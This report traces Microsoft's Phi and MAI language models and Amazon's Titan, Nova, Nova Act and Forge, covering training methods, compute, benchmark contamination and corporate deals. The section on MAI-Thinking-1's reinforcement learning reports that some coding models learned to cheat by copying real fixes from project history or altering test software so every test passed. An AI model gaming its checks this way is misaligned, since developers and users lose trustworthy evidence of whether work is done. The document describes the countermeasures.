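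A 350-million-parameter version scored 12% on HumanEval when trained on unfiltered code, 18% with filtered code, 20% once the team added the textbooks, and 45% after training on the exercises. The exercises, which have the same format as HumanEval's problems, therefore contributed by far the most, and the textbooks in the paper's title contributed the least.

### From phi-1.5 to phi-4-reasoning

Later Phi models applied the same approach to general reasoning and used far more data. In the table, GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and MATH is a set of competition math problems.

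| Model | Released | Parameters | Training tokens | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 | June 2023 | 1.3 billion | 50 billion | HumanEval 50.6% |
| phi-1.5 | September 2023 | 1.3 billion | 150 billion | GSM8K 40.2%, by writing code |
| phi-2 | December 2023 | 2.7 billion | 1.4 trillion | Level with or ahead of the 13-billion Llama 2 |
| phi-3 | From April 2024 | 3.8 to 14 billion | 3.3 to 4.8 trillion | Largest: MMLU 77.9%, MATH 44.6% |
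| phi-4 | December 2024 | 14 billion | About 10 trillion | MMLU 84.8%, MATH 80.4% |
| phi-4-reasoning | April 2025 | 14 billion | phi-4's, plus fine-tuning | Ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini in maths and science |

With phi-1.5, the team moved from code to common sense and everyday English. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) reports results comparable to those of models five to ten times as large. Even a variant trained only on filtered web pages beat other models of its size, so careful filtering probably accounts for a good part of the gains. Adding web text to the synthetic text raised the HumanEval score from 34.1% to 41.4%.

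Microsoft doubled the model's size for phi-2. The Verge Today's *Microsoft says its newest compact “small language model,” Phi-2, is bigger* (2023) compares phi-2 with Meta's Llama 2. The team trained phi-3 in two phases, a long one on mostly filtered web text and a second on mostly synthetic text. The smallest phi-3 model could run on a phone. In August 2024 Microsoft added a mixture-of-experts model and one that processes images, according to *A story of SLM*, a timeline of the family.

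Phi-4 still took relatively little computation to run, but training it took an estimated 8.4 × 10²³ operations, nearly as many as Megatron-Turing NLG (8.6 × 10²³), which had 38 times as many parameters. These estimates use the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D, or six operations per parameter per training token. *Reasoning Beyond Limits*, a 2025 survey, reports that training phi-4 took 21 days on 1,920 Nvidia H100 GPUs.

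### How phi-4 beat its teacher

OpenAI's models, mainly GPT-4o, generated much of phi-4's training text. Yet phi-4 outscored GPT-4o on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions (56.1% to 50.6%), and on MATH (80.4% to 74.6%). If phi-4 had only copied GPT-4o's answers, it should have copied the mistakes too. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes several techniques that put more into the training data than a single GPT-4o answer contains.

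The team collected human-written questions, had a model answer each one several times and kept the most common answer. If a model is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 25 about 85%. Real errors are not fully independent, so the actual gain is smaller. The team also dropped questions on which every answer agreed, because they were too easy, and questions on which the answers varied widely.

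To check the synthetic code, the team ran it against tests automatically. They also took existing code and had a model write an instruction that would lead to it. The student model then learned to produce the original code, which may be better than anything the teacher model would have written.

A long solution often succeeds or fails because of a few "pivotal tokens". To find them, the team's software stops an answer partway, has the model finish it many times and counts how often the result matches the answer key. It keeps dividing the answer until it finds single tokens where the success rate rises or falls sharply. The model then trains on pairs that share the same text up to that point but differ in the next token, with the better token marked as preferred. A token that lowers the success rate is often not a mistake. In one example, both ways of clearing fractions from an equation were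 valid, but the model finished correctly more often after one of them.

Synthetic text made up 40% of the pre-training mixture, and the model was trained on it almost 14 times. In smaller experiments, training on synthetic text 12 times worked better than training on it four times and using new web pages for the rest. But a 13-billion-parameter model trained without web data scored 14.8 points lower than phi-3 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, and 12.1 points higher on HumanEval, a coding test.

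The team therefore kept some web text, but phi-4 still did poorly on factual questions. It scored 3.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, compared with 39.4% for GPT-4o and 7.6% for the phi-3 model of the same size. It also followed precise formatting instructions much less reliably than GPT-4o. Phi-4 was better than GPT-4o, its teacher model, at exam-style maths and science, but generally worse at other things.

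Microsoft returned to plainer distillation with Phi-4-reasoning. It fine-tuned phi-4 on worked solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini so that the model writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils Phi-4-Reasoning Small Language Models to Rival OpenAI’s o3-Mini*. McKay reports in *Microsoft’s Phi-4 Reasoning Models Push the Limits of Small AI* that Phi-4-reasoning beat both o1-mini and a 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1.

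### Did the models train on the tests?

Critics suspected that Phi's scores were high because its training data resembled the tests. Training data can resemble a test because it contains actual test questions, which is contamination in the strict sense, or because a team has produced huge numbers of exercises in the test's style without copying any of its questions.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) tested this for arithmetic. The researchers' employer, the data company Scale AI, paid people to write a new set of problems, GSM1k, without help from language models. The researchers matched the new problems to GSM8K in number of steps and size of answers. GSM1k had 1,250 problems in the first version of the study and 1,205 in the revised one. When people were shown four GSM8K problems and one new one, they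 picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. People also solved slightly more of the new problems in 15 minutes. A model that does clearly worse on GSM1k has therefore probably benefited from something specific to GSM8K.

In the first version, from May 2024, the worst model dropped by 13 points and phi-3 by almost 10. The revised version raised the limit on each answer from 256 to 1,000 tokens, and its largest drop was 8 points. Phi-2 fell from 56.6% to 50.4% and the smallest phi-3 from 78.8% to 74.8%, while GPT-4 and Claude showed little or no drop. Phi-3's drop also nearly vanished with a different prompt, whose worked examples did not come from GSM8K.

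The revised numbers are much more favorable to Phi. Phi-2's drop is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but phi-3 solved three-quarters of the new problems, so it can clearly do school arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues also doubt that leaked questions explain all the gaps they found. They suggest that some developers collect data similar to a benchmark, or choose the version of a model that does best on it.

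The phi-1 team had tried to answer the charge in advance. A search for shared runs of 13 words between the exercises and HumanEval turned up four matches, all of them false alarms. The team then deleted every exercise that even loosely resembled a HumanEval problem, up to 354,000 of the 880,000, and trained phi-1 again. These are the results after the heaviest deletion:

| HumanEval problems | Original phi-1 | Retrained phi-1 | StarCoder |
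|---|---|---|---|
| 116 with a close match in the original exercises | 59.5% | 52.6% | 45.7% |
| 48 without one | 29.2% | 27.1% | 31.2% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 45.1% | 41.5% |

Gunasekar and colleagues emphasise the bottom row, where the retrained phi-1 still beats a much larger model. This is good evidence against simple copying. But phi-1's whole lead comes from problems of a kind that its exercises covered, and on the other 48 it solved two fewer than StarCoder. The team also had colleagues who hadn't seen the exercises write 50 unusual problems, and used GPT-4 to mark the answers. The researchers described phi-1's score as significantly higher than StarCoder's, but the scores were 52% and 51%. Matching StarCoder at a twelfth of the size was still impressive, but less so than the HumanEval scores suggest.

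The team had a better answer to the charge of contamination for phi-4. It tested the finished model on American school maths competitions from November 2024, held after it had collected all the training data. Phi-4 beat much larger models there too, so its maths ability was real. But on the team's own private benchmark of mostly original questions, phi-4 scored 56.2%, slightly below the cheaper GPT-4o mini and well below GPT-4o's 72.4%. The strict charge of contamination looks weak for phi-1 and phi-4, but the broader charge that Phi's data suited the popular tests unusually well seems largely right.

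### What came of it

Sébastien Bubeck, who led the Phi research, left for OpenAI in October 2024. Microsoft continued the series in March 2026 with Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B, which combines phi-4-reasoning with an existing model that turns images into numbers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft open-sources multimodal reasoning model with 15B parameters* (2026). The combined model can read charts and navigate a computer screen, and VentureBeat reports that its weights are open. Another version, Phi Silica, runs locally on Windows laptops with AI chips, and Microsoft was still updating it in 2026, according to the company's *KB5079265*.

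By then, Phi was no longer Microsoft's main language model project. Thurrott's *Build 2026* (2026) reports that the company's first flagship reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, came from its Superintelligence team in June 2026. Microsoft pre-trains the MAI models without any synthetic text.

Phi's scores are now of historical interest, but other developers took up its methods. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used a filter much like phi-1's to build FineWeb-Edu, a large open collection of educational web pages, and tried to recreate phi-1.5's textbooks in its Cosmopedia dataset. *BeyondWeb* (2025), on synthetic data for training runs of trillions of tokens, cites phi-4. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026) cites phi-1.5 and studies how to organise synthetic textbooks as whole books. ZeRO has probably had wider influence than Phi, because it helps with any large model, whatever the data. Microsoft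 released it in DeepSpeed, its free training library. PyTorch, the most widely used software for building models, later added its own version.

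## Microsoft AI, from the Inflection deal to its own large models

The MAI models that displaced Phi come from Microsoft AI, a unit Microsoft set up in March 2024. Its chief executive and chief scientist came from the startup Inflection, but most of its staff came from Microsoft's Copilot, Bing and Edge teams.

### What Microsoft paid for

Inflection had about 70 employees and a chatbot called Pi, which it designed to be warm and good at reading emotions. It had raised $1.3 billion in 2023 from investors including Microsoft and Nvidia. Its founders were Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind; the researcher Karén Simonyan; and Reid Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI, Simonyan became its chief scientist, and most of their staff joined them. The rest of Inflection turned to selling AI to businesses.

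Bloomberg reported that Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the hiring. Microsoft already had better models from OpenAI, so the licence was probably worth much less to it than $620 million. If the whole $650 million was for the team, it came to about $9 million per employee.

Inflection used the licence fee to pay its investors, who also kept their shares in the remaining company. The Information reported that early investors got back 1.5 times what they had put in and those who joined in 2023 got 1.1 times. Those multiples can't apply to all the money Inflection had raised, because the total would be nearly $1.8 billion, more than the licence fee. Part of the 2023 round was cloud credit and Microsoft was one of the investors, which probably explains much of the difference.

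### When hiring counts as a merger

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a formal review in July 2024. Microsoft argued that hiring people promotes competition and that regulators shouldn't treat it as a merger. But UK merger law covers the takeover of an "enterprise", defined as all or part of a business's activities. The CMA reasoned that by hiring nearly the whole team, with its know-how, and licensing the technology the team had built, Microsoft had gained at least part of Inflection's ability to develop models and chatbots, even though it had bought no shares.

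The CMA cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. Its chatbot, Pi, had a very small share of UK chatbot visits and had not sustained any growth in users. Competitors told the CMA that Pi's emotional skills put little pressure on them. A similar deal for a more successful chatbot company could therefore fail in the UK.

The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but dropped the matter when the member states that had asked for a review withdrew their requests. Germany's competition authority agreed that hiring a team can be a merger but found that Inflection had too little business in Germany for it to review the deal.

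In June 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission began investigating whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid reporting it. Companies had to report most acquisitions above $119.5 million that year, but hiring staff and taking a non-exclusive licence do not normally count as an acquisition. The inquiry has not led to any publicly known case, so the structure still seems to work in the US.

### The Superintelligence team

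Microsoft AI took 17 months to release a large language model of its own, partly because the contract with OpenAI limited what Microsoft could build. It first released a further-trained version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to systems-analysis.ru's *MAI (Microsoft)*. MAI-1-preview followed in August 2025. Microsoft trained this mixture-of-experts model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and it entered LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, in about 13th place for text. This ranking was respectable for a first attempt, but Microsoft still had access to better models from OpenAI.

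In November 2025, days after the new OpenAI contract freed Microsoft to pursue general AI on its own, Suleyman announced the MAI Superintelligence Team. Its stated aim is "humanist superintelligence", which Suleyman defines in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* as very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. Such systems would focus on particular problems and usually on particular fields. He contrasts them with "an unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy".

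This is a direction more than a limit, because it doesn't specify how much autonomy is too much. Microsoft later tried to turn the idea into rules with a code of conduct for its models. However, the team's first flagship model, MAI-Thinking-1, is general-purpose, and Microsoft trained it to work through long software tasks on its own.

In March 2026, Satya Nadella put Jacob Andreou in charge of Copilot for both consumers and businesses, which let Suleyman concentrate on models. Ali Farhadi joined that year from the Allen Institute for AI, a Seattle non-profit known for publishing its models' training data and code. By August, Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence team and talking to Foley about tuning its models for specific industries. Suleyman remained head of Microsoft AI.

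### How Microsoft built MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's technical report *MAI-Thinking-1* (June 2026) describes the training in unusual detail. The base model, MAI-Base-1, has 962 billion parameters, of which 34.7 billion are active for each token. Its 78 layers alternate between ordinary layers and mixture-of-experts layers, in which a small router sends each token to 8 of 512 experts. The model compresses the token's data before sending it, which reduces traffic between chips.

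Before it adopted a new design or dataset, the team tested it on a "scaling ladder" of eight model sizes, from 365 million to 35.6 billion active parameters. Within each experiment, every model got the same number of training tokens per active parameter. The team then fitted a curve to the results of its existing design:

**L = b × C⁻ᵅ + E**

L is the model's error on text it has not seen, C is the training compute, and E is the error that would remain no matter how much compute the team used. The constants b and α come from the data. The team could use the curve to work out how much compute the existing design would need to match a new one, then divide that by the compute the new one had used to get what it called the efficiency gain. A gain of 1.3 means the existing design would need 30% more compute than the new one to match it.

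The team tried putting experts in every layer but kept the alternating layers. The best version with experts in every layer had a gain of 1.03 measured by operations but only 0.82 measured by training time, because the chips ran that design less efficiently.

Results from small models can still fail to hold at larger scale. In an earlier generation, the team compared two training mixtures, one with more code and one with more science and maths. The science-heavy mixture produced better science results in small models, so the team trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on each mixture, using about 20 trillion tokens per model. Halfway through training, the code-heavy model overtook the other on science. The team suspects the cause was two repetitive science sources, which made up 11.8% of the science-heavy mixture and 0.3% of the code-heavy one. It thinks small models learned a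 lot from these sources, but larger models ran out of new things to learn from them.

The two large models together took about 5.5 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D. That is nearly 90% of what MAI-Base-1's pre-training took, so the programme as a whole used far more compute than the final run.

Code made up 54.6% of MAI-Base-1's pre-training text, science and maths 21.2%, and general web text 14.9%. Non-technical text in languages other than English made up 1.6%. Training went through the maths data more than five times on average but used only about half of the available web text. The team chose the mixture using a score in which coding counted for half.

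### What the training cost

Training had three stages. The later ones used better material selected from the same data and taught the model to handle longer documents.

| Stage | Tokens | Longest text the model could use at once | GB200 processors | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 30 trillion | 16,384 tokens | 8,192 | 6.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Mid-training, first part | 3.4 trillion | 65,536 tokens | 8,192 | 7.1 × 10²³ |
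| Mid-training, second part | 150 billion | 262,144 tokens | 4,096 | 3.1 × 10²² |

The total is 6 × 34.7 × 10⁹ × 33.55 × 10¹² ≈ 7.0 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times as many as for phi-4. This excludes reinforcement learning and the extra computation for long texts.

The processors ran at about 20% of their rated 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that speed, pre-training should take just under 18 days. It took 19, including restarts after failures. The speed was low partly because Microsoft chose to make its runs exactly repeatable, which rules out some faster methods but makes errors much easier to trace. All three stages together used roughly 4.2 million processor-hours, which would cost about $17 million at an assumed $4 an hour.

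Microsoft trained the model on about 970 tokens per active parameter, while its tests of new designs used 100 to 200. A larger model trained on fewer tokens would have made better use of the same training compute. But Microsoft pays for every answer the model generates, so it makes sense to spend more on training to get a smaller model.

Microsoft compared MAI-Base-1 with open models on text that none of them should have seen. It measured how many bits each model needs to encode a byte of text, where fewer is better. On code, MAI-Base-1 needed 0.2441 bits per byte, slightly fewer than Kimi K2 (0.2478), which has a similar number of active parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.4 times as many active parameters, was best on all four tests and needed 0.2401 on code.

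### Learning to reason by trial and error

MAI-Base-1 had not been trained on worked reasoning from another model, so it had to learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The model first made 16 attempts at each problem. If between 5% and 80% of them succeeded, it then made 128. The team discarded the other problems because a model learns little from problems that it always or never solves.

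Software then scored each attempt against the rest of the group:

**A = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation**

A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so if 32 of 128 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then gets a score of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely.

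Large changes can wreck the model, so the training objective limits them. For each token, it uses the smaller of two values:

**min(r × A, clip(r) × A)**

Here r is the token's probability in the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clip function keeps r between 0.4 and 2.5 + k. When k is zero, making a token in a correct answer more than 2.5 times as likely brings no further benefit.

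The basic method, GRPO, came from DeepSeek. Microsoft made two changes to it:

- Software adjusts k, between 0 and 2.5, according to how varied the model's choices are. When the model becomes too predictable, k rises so that unlikely but successful tokens can gain more. When the choices become too random, k falls.
- The formula above doesn't limit the penalty for a token in a wrong answer that has become much more likely. Microsoft found that such penalties sometimes caused sudden, destructive changes, so it capped r at 50 in every case.

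The reward also penalized long answers, especially on easy problems. For an answer half the maximum length, the penalty was 0.1 on a problem that the model solved 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 on one it solved 10% of the time. The model could therefore reason for longer where that was likely to help. Another penalty applied when the model switched into other languages while reasoning, which tended to happen shortly before training became unstable.

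Microsoft trained three specialist models separately: one for science, maths and competitive programming, one for software work with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then fine-tuned a single model on their answers and finished with a short round of reinforcement learning. Separate training let three teams work at once and kept the different rewards from interfering with each other.

Some of the software models learned to cheat by searching a project's history for the real fix and copying it, or by altering the testing software so that every test passed. Microsoft responded by deleting the later history, hiding the tests and restoring the test files before grading. The safety specialist's rewards treated harmful answers and needless refusals as defects, with larger penalties for the more dangerous ones, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026).

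### What "no distillation" covers

Microsoft says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from third-party models. Phi's training, by contrast, relied on text from OpenAI's models. Microsoft argues that a model trained to imitate another inherits the other model's design choices and adapts poorly to new situations. There is also a commercial reason to avoid distillation, since a model that learned from OpenAI's answers would leave Microsoft dependent on OpenAI for the next improvement.

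Microsoft repeatedly distilled its own models. When a reinforcement learning run collapsed, or a better base model became available, the team fine-tuned a fresh model on about a million successful solutions from the earlier run and continued from there. It combined the three specialists in the same way. This is distillation by the usual definition, but it is consistent with Microsoft's claim about "third-party" distillation because it doesn't use another company's model.

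Microsoft did use other companies' work in smaller ways. MAI-Base-1 uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, because it fitted Microsoft's existing tools. Microsoft also used a small Qwen model from Alibaba to help find near-duplicate documents. Neither use involved training on another model's answers.

AI-generated text that other people posted online is a more serious problem for the claim. Microsoft collected web pages up to September 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's launch, and tried to filter out AI-written material. No filter catches all of it, so MAI-Base-1 almost certainly learned from some of OpenAI's output by accident. This is a much weaker form of copying than deliberately collecting a teacher model's answers.

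*Microsoft strikes out on its own* points out that Microsoft has not disclosed its full list of datasets and providers, so outsiders can't check any of this closely. The company calls the data "clean", but while some of it is licensed, much of it comes from web crawls. Microsoft says its own crawler obeys sites' instructions to keep out, but that doesn't mean the people who wrote the text gave permission.

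### Benchmarks and human ratings

| Test | Task | MAI-Thinking-1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software projects | 52.8% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Competitive programming | 87.7% |
| AIME 2025 | American school maths competition | 97.0% |
| AIME 2026 | The next year's competition | 94.5% |

The technical report and the launch post, which Microsoft updated in August, both give 97.0% for AIME 2025, so that is a better figure than the 95.9% that has also appeared. The choice hardly matters, because the two figures differ by only a third of a problem in a 30-problem competition. Neither corresponds to a whole number of problems, so both must be averages over several attempts.

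The 2026 result is better evidence of the model's ability than the 2025 result, because the 2026 competition took place after Microsoft had finished collecting web pages and code. The model solved about 28 of its 30 problems. The 2025 competition took place before Microsoft collected its web data, so that data may have included the questions and answers despite the company's efforts to remove them.

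Microsoft also had professional raters from the data company Surge compare MAI-Thinking-1 with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in a blind test on 1,276 tasks, and they preferred MAI-Thinking-1's answers overall. Microsoft describes the model as level with Anthropic's larger Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. These were strong results for a first reasoning model of its size, but by the autumn Anthropic had released newer models and Microsoft was measuring itself against Opus 5.5.

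### MAI-Base-2 and the quarter of the compute

Microsoft finished pre-training the much larger MAI-Base-2 in October 2026, after 38 days on 16,000 GB200 processors, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. If each processor ran as fast as it did for MAI-Base-1, the training took about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times as many as for the earlier model. That would be enough to train MAI-Base-2, which has 80 billion active parameters, on about 55 trillion tokens.

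Suleyman told staff that Microsoft's model beat the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol with a quarter of the compute. 凤凰网 reports that he was relying on private tests of how well each model predicts patterns in information. If he is right about the compute, OpenAI used about 10²⁶ operations for that base model.

Better evidence on quality came in November, when OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs report their models' log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. OpenAI's results ran from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 to below 0.8 for its newest models. Suleyman replied that MAI-Base-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol (Faisal, 2026, *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard*). This was a more modest claim than he had made to staff a month earlier. MAI-Base-2 and the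 Sol base model are probably about equal, and OpenAI's newest models are better.

The November score is not evidence for the claim about using a quarter of the compute. Microsoft is well placed to know how much compute OpenAI used, since it supplies much of OpenAI's computing, but it also has an obvious interest in the comparison.

Suleyman also said that MAI-Base-2 needed only a twelfth of DeepSeek's compute, without specifying which DeepSeek model. The claim can be roughly checked for DeepSeek V4 Pro. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the startup Magic, reports that Magic matched V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of its compute, which was half of what GPT-3 took. This puts V4 Pro at about 8 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the estimate for MAI-Base-2. Suleyman therefore can't have meant total compute if he was talking about V4 Pro. He probably meant that Microsoft's new methods could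 reach the same quality with a twelfth of the operations.

That would be a very fast improvement. MAI-Base-1 took about as much compute as V4 Pro and was slightly worse, so nearly all of the twelvefold gain would have to come from changes Microsoft made between its two models. Magic, a small startup, claims a larger gain, which makes Microsoft's more believable but less remarkable.

A good base model is also only the start of a product. In mid-November, Microsoft AI still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its reasoning model.

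### Cheaper models for narrower jobs

Microsoft has been readier to sell its models on price than to claim that they are the best. It launched a first group of seven in June 2026, covering images, voice, transcription, coding and reasoning, as Microsoft AI's *Building a hill-climbing machine* describes, and another seven on 17 November. The company compares two of the November models with its competitors' as follows:

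| Model | Compared with | Quality | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol | 98% | About 40% |
| MAI Code 2 | Anthropic's Opus 5.5 | 96% | 5% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna | Equal | 65% |
| MAI Code 2 Flash | Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 | Equal | 20% |

Whether 96% of the quality for 5% of the price is a bargain depends on what a failure costs. Suppose each model attempts 100 tasks. Opus 5.5 completes 75 at $5 per attempt, and MAI Code 2 completes 72 at 25 cents per attempt. The customer saves $475 by using MAI Code 2 but has three more failures. MAI Code 2 is the better buy if each of those failures costs less than about $158, which is probably true of routine fixes but not of a fault that brings down a payment system. The ratio may also not hold on other work. *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026) warns of a "cliff" in the model's results on SWE-Atlas,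 another coding benchmark.

Microsoft can save money most reliably inside its own products, where it knows what users ask for. It trained a small model for Excel by having the model carry out spreadsheet tasks and grading the results. According to Microsoft AI's *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel*, user feedback suggests that the model is as good as GPT-5.6 for the most common tasks. The model also runs on older Nvidia chips, so Microsoft can keep the newest ones for other work.

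Microsoft is also designing its models and its own Maia 200 chip together. At its June conference, it reported a 1.4-fold gain in performance per watt from running MAI models entirely on Maia (Microsoft AI, *Microsoft Build 2026*, 2026). Each task that Microsoft moves to its own models and chips reduces its dependence on OpenAI and Nvidia, even if customers still choose another company's model for their hardest work.

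## Amazon's own models, from Titan and Nova to Ergo

Microsoft's contract with OpenAI held back its own model programme until 2025. Amazon had no such contract and announced its first family of large language models, Titan, in April 2023. It replaced Titan with a second family, Nova, in December 2024, but had largely given up on Nova by July 2026. A reorganized team with a much narrower plan developed Amazon's next model, Ergo, which was released in December 2026.

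### Titan and the AGI group

Amazon announced Titan with Bedrock, its model rental service. The Titan text models drafted and summarized documents. Another Titan model produced embeddings, lists of numbers that let software find passages with similar meanings. The largest text model, released in May 2024, could take in 32,000 tokens at once, compared with 200,000 for Anthropic's Claude 3. Amazon offered both through Bedrock, so customers could choose Claude for harder work.

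In mid-2023 Amazon made Rohit Prasad, who had led the science behind its Alexa voice assistant, head scientist for artificial general intelligence (AGI). Prasad told GeekWire that Silicon Valley tended to treat AGI as "some kind of a god power". He described his group's aim more modestly, as building generally intelligent systems that customers can specialize.

### What Nova offered in 2024

Nova, which Amazon launched in December 2024, was a serious family of models. Amazon has not disclosed how many parameters they have, but it sold the models that produce text in four sizes:

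| Model | Input | Longest input, in tokens | Price per million tokens (input / output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Text | 128,000 | $0.035 / $0.14 |
| Lite | Text, images, video | 300,000 | $0.06 / $0.24 |
| Pro | Text, images, video | 300,000 | $0.80 / $3.20 |
| Premier (from April 2025) | Text, images, video | 1 million | $2.50 / $12.50 |

Two more models, Canvas and Reel, generated images and short videos, respectively. Prasad told Fortune (2024) that Prime Video wanted recaps of past seasons and that Amazon's advertising business needed a model that could make videos.

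The technical report, Langford, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The Amazon Nova Family of Models*, compares Nova with its competitors. Nova Pro, the best model at launch, was a little behind the leaders:

| Test | Nova Pro | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 85.9% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| MATH (maths) | 76.6% | 76.6% | 78.3% |
| HumanEval (coding) | 89.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

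Price was the main attraction. Amazon said the models were at least 75% cheaper than comparable ones on its cloud, according to Fortune (2024). The claim is about right for Nova Pro. A customer who sent 3 million tokens and got 1 million back would have paid $5.60, 77% less than the $24 charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $3 per million tokens sent and $15 per million received.

Amazon trained Nova on its own Trainium chips as well as on Nvidia's A100 and H100, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Nova (Amazon)*. Chips normally store each layer's intermediate results until they calculate how to adjust the parameters. Amazon's software discarded some of these results and recomputed them when needed, which roughly halved memory use with little extra computation.

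Amazon says less about the training data. It has a licence to use content from the New York Times, but Stanford CRFM's *Amazon Transparency Report* gives the company no credit for disclosing its licensed sources, because Amazon doesn't make clear whether there are others.

### The Adept and Covariant deals

Amazon made two licence-and-hire deals in 2024, with Adept in June and Covariant in August. Adept was building agents that use ordinary software by clicking and typing. Covariant had trained a foundation model for warehouse robots, and its founders included Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor known for work on reinforcement learning.

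In December 2024 Amazon opened an AGI lab in San Francisco under Adept's chief executive, David Luan. It began with several dozen people from Adept and grew to about 80, according to GeekWire.

Amazon previewed the lab's main product, Nova Act, in March 2025. It is a model and toolkit for building agents that work in a web browser. A developer breaks a job into small instructions, such as "open the calendar" and "choose the first free morning", and puts ordinary code between them to check the results.

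Amazon trained Nova Act with reinforcement learning in hundreds of simulated web environments. These are artificial websites on which an agent can practise without placing real orders or running into a site's defences against bots. The basic cycle is:

1. Software resets the site and gives the agent a task, such as booking a room for two nights.
2. The agent looks at the page and clicks, types or scrolls, then looks at the result and continues.
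3. When the agent stops, a checker tests whether it has done the task, for example by looking for the right booking in the site's database.
4. Training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely.

When Nova Act fully launched in December 2025, Amazon (2025) reported 90% reliability on browser workflows that early customers had built. To reach 90% on a 20-step workflow that one mistake would ruin, each step has to succeed about 99.5% of the time. But customers usually adjust a workflow until it works, and drop those that never do, so the figure does not predict how Nova Act would do on a new task.

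### Nova 2 and Nova Forge

Amazon announced Nova 2 at the same event. Nova 2 Lite is a cheap model for documents and customer support that can take in a million tokens, according to AWS. Nova 2 Sonic handles spoken conversation, and Nova 2 Pro was designed for harder work. Nova 2 Omni, which Amazon offered only as a preview, accepts text, images, video and speech and produces text and images.

The more original product was Nova Forge, a service for companies that want a model with their own knowledge built in. Companies usually fine-tune a finished model on their documents. This often makes the model worse at other things, because training changes parameters that its general skills also depend on. Mixing in some of the original training data reduces the damage, but developers rarely release that data, even when they release the weights.

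Forge gives customers access to both the data and earlier versions of the model:

1. The customer picks a checkpoint, which is a copy of Nova that Amazon saved partway through training. It can come from pre-training, from the middle stage that follows, or from post-training.
2. The customer mixes its own data with data that Amazon has selected for training Nova.
3. Training continues on the mixture. The model learns the customer's material while it still has to predict general text, so it forgets less.
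4. The customer can add reinforcement learning with its own tasks and grading software.
5. The finished model runs on Bedrock.

An early checkpoint is useful for a customer with a lot of unusual data, such as a drug company with its own chemistry records, because the data can shape the model before its behaviour is settled. The customer then has to do more of the later training. A company that only wants a particular style of answer is probably better off starting from a finished model.

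The computing can be fairly cheap. Suppose a customer mixes 10 billion tokens of its own with 30 billion of Amazon's and trains a model with 20 billion active parameters. At about six operations per active parameter per token, this takes 4.8 × 10²¹ operations, or about 3,300 hours on a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. At $2 an hour, that costs under $7,000. Access to Forge reportedly cost $100,000 a year at launch, so such a customer would be paying mostly for the checkpoints and data.

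Axios' *Amazon debuts Nova Forge and next-gen chips* (2025) lists Reddit, Sony and Booking.com among Forge's first customers. Forge makes sense for Amazon because a company that trains on a private Nova checkpoint can't easily take its work to another cloud. This lock-in could put off cautious buyers, who would also depend on Amazon to keep improving Nova.

### From many models to one

Two weeks after the Nova 2 launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, announced in a public memo that he was putting AI models, chip design and quantum computing under Peter DeSantis. DeSantis had been at Amazon for 27 years and had led the launch of its main cloud computing service in 2006. Abbeel took over the frontier model research team, which builds the base model. Prasad left at the end of the year. Jassy credited Prasad's group with twelve models that tens of thousands of companies used.

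A chip takes years to design, and the design depends on what models will need, such as more memory or faster links between chips. One manager in charge of both models and chips can settle trade-offs between these needs more easily than two separate divisions can. Jassy chose an infrastructure executive over an AI researcher, which also suggests that he thought Amazon's advantage lay in running models cheaply at a large scale.

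Luan left in February 2026, and Amazon closed the San Francisco lab that summer as part of wider cuts to the AGI organization. By then more than a dozen of the people from Adept had left. The cuts included jobs in model customization, post-training and data services, according to eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026).

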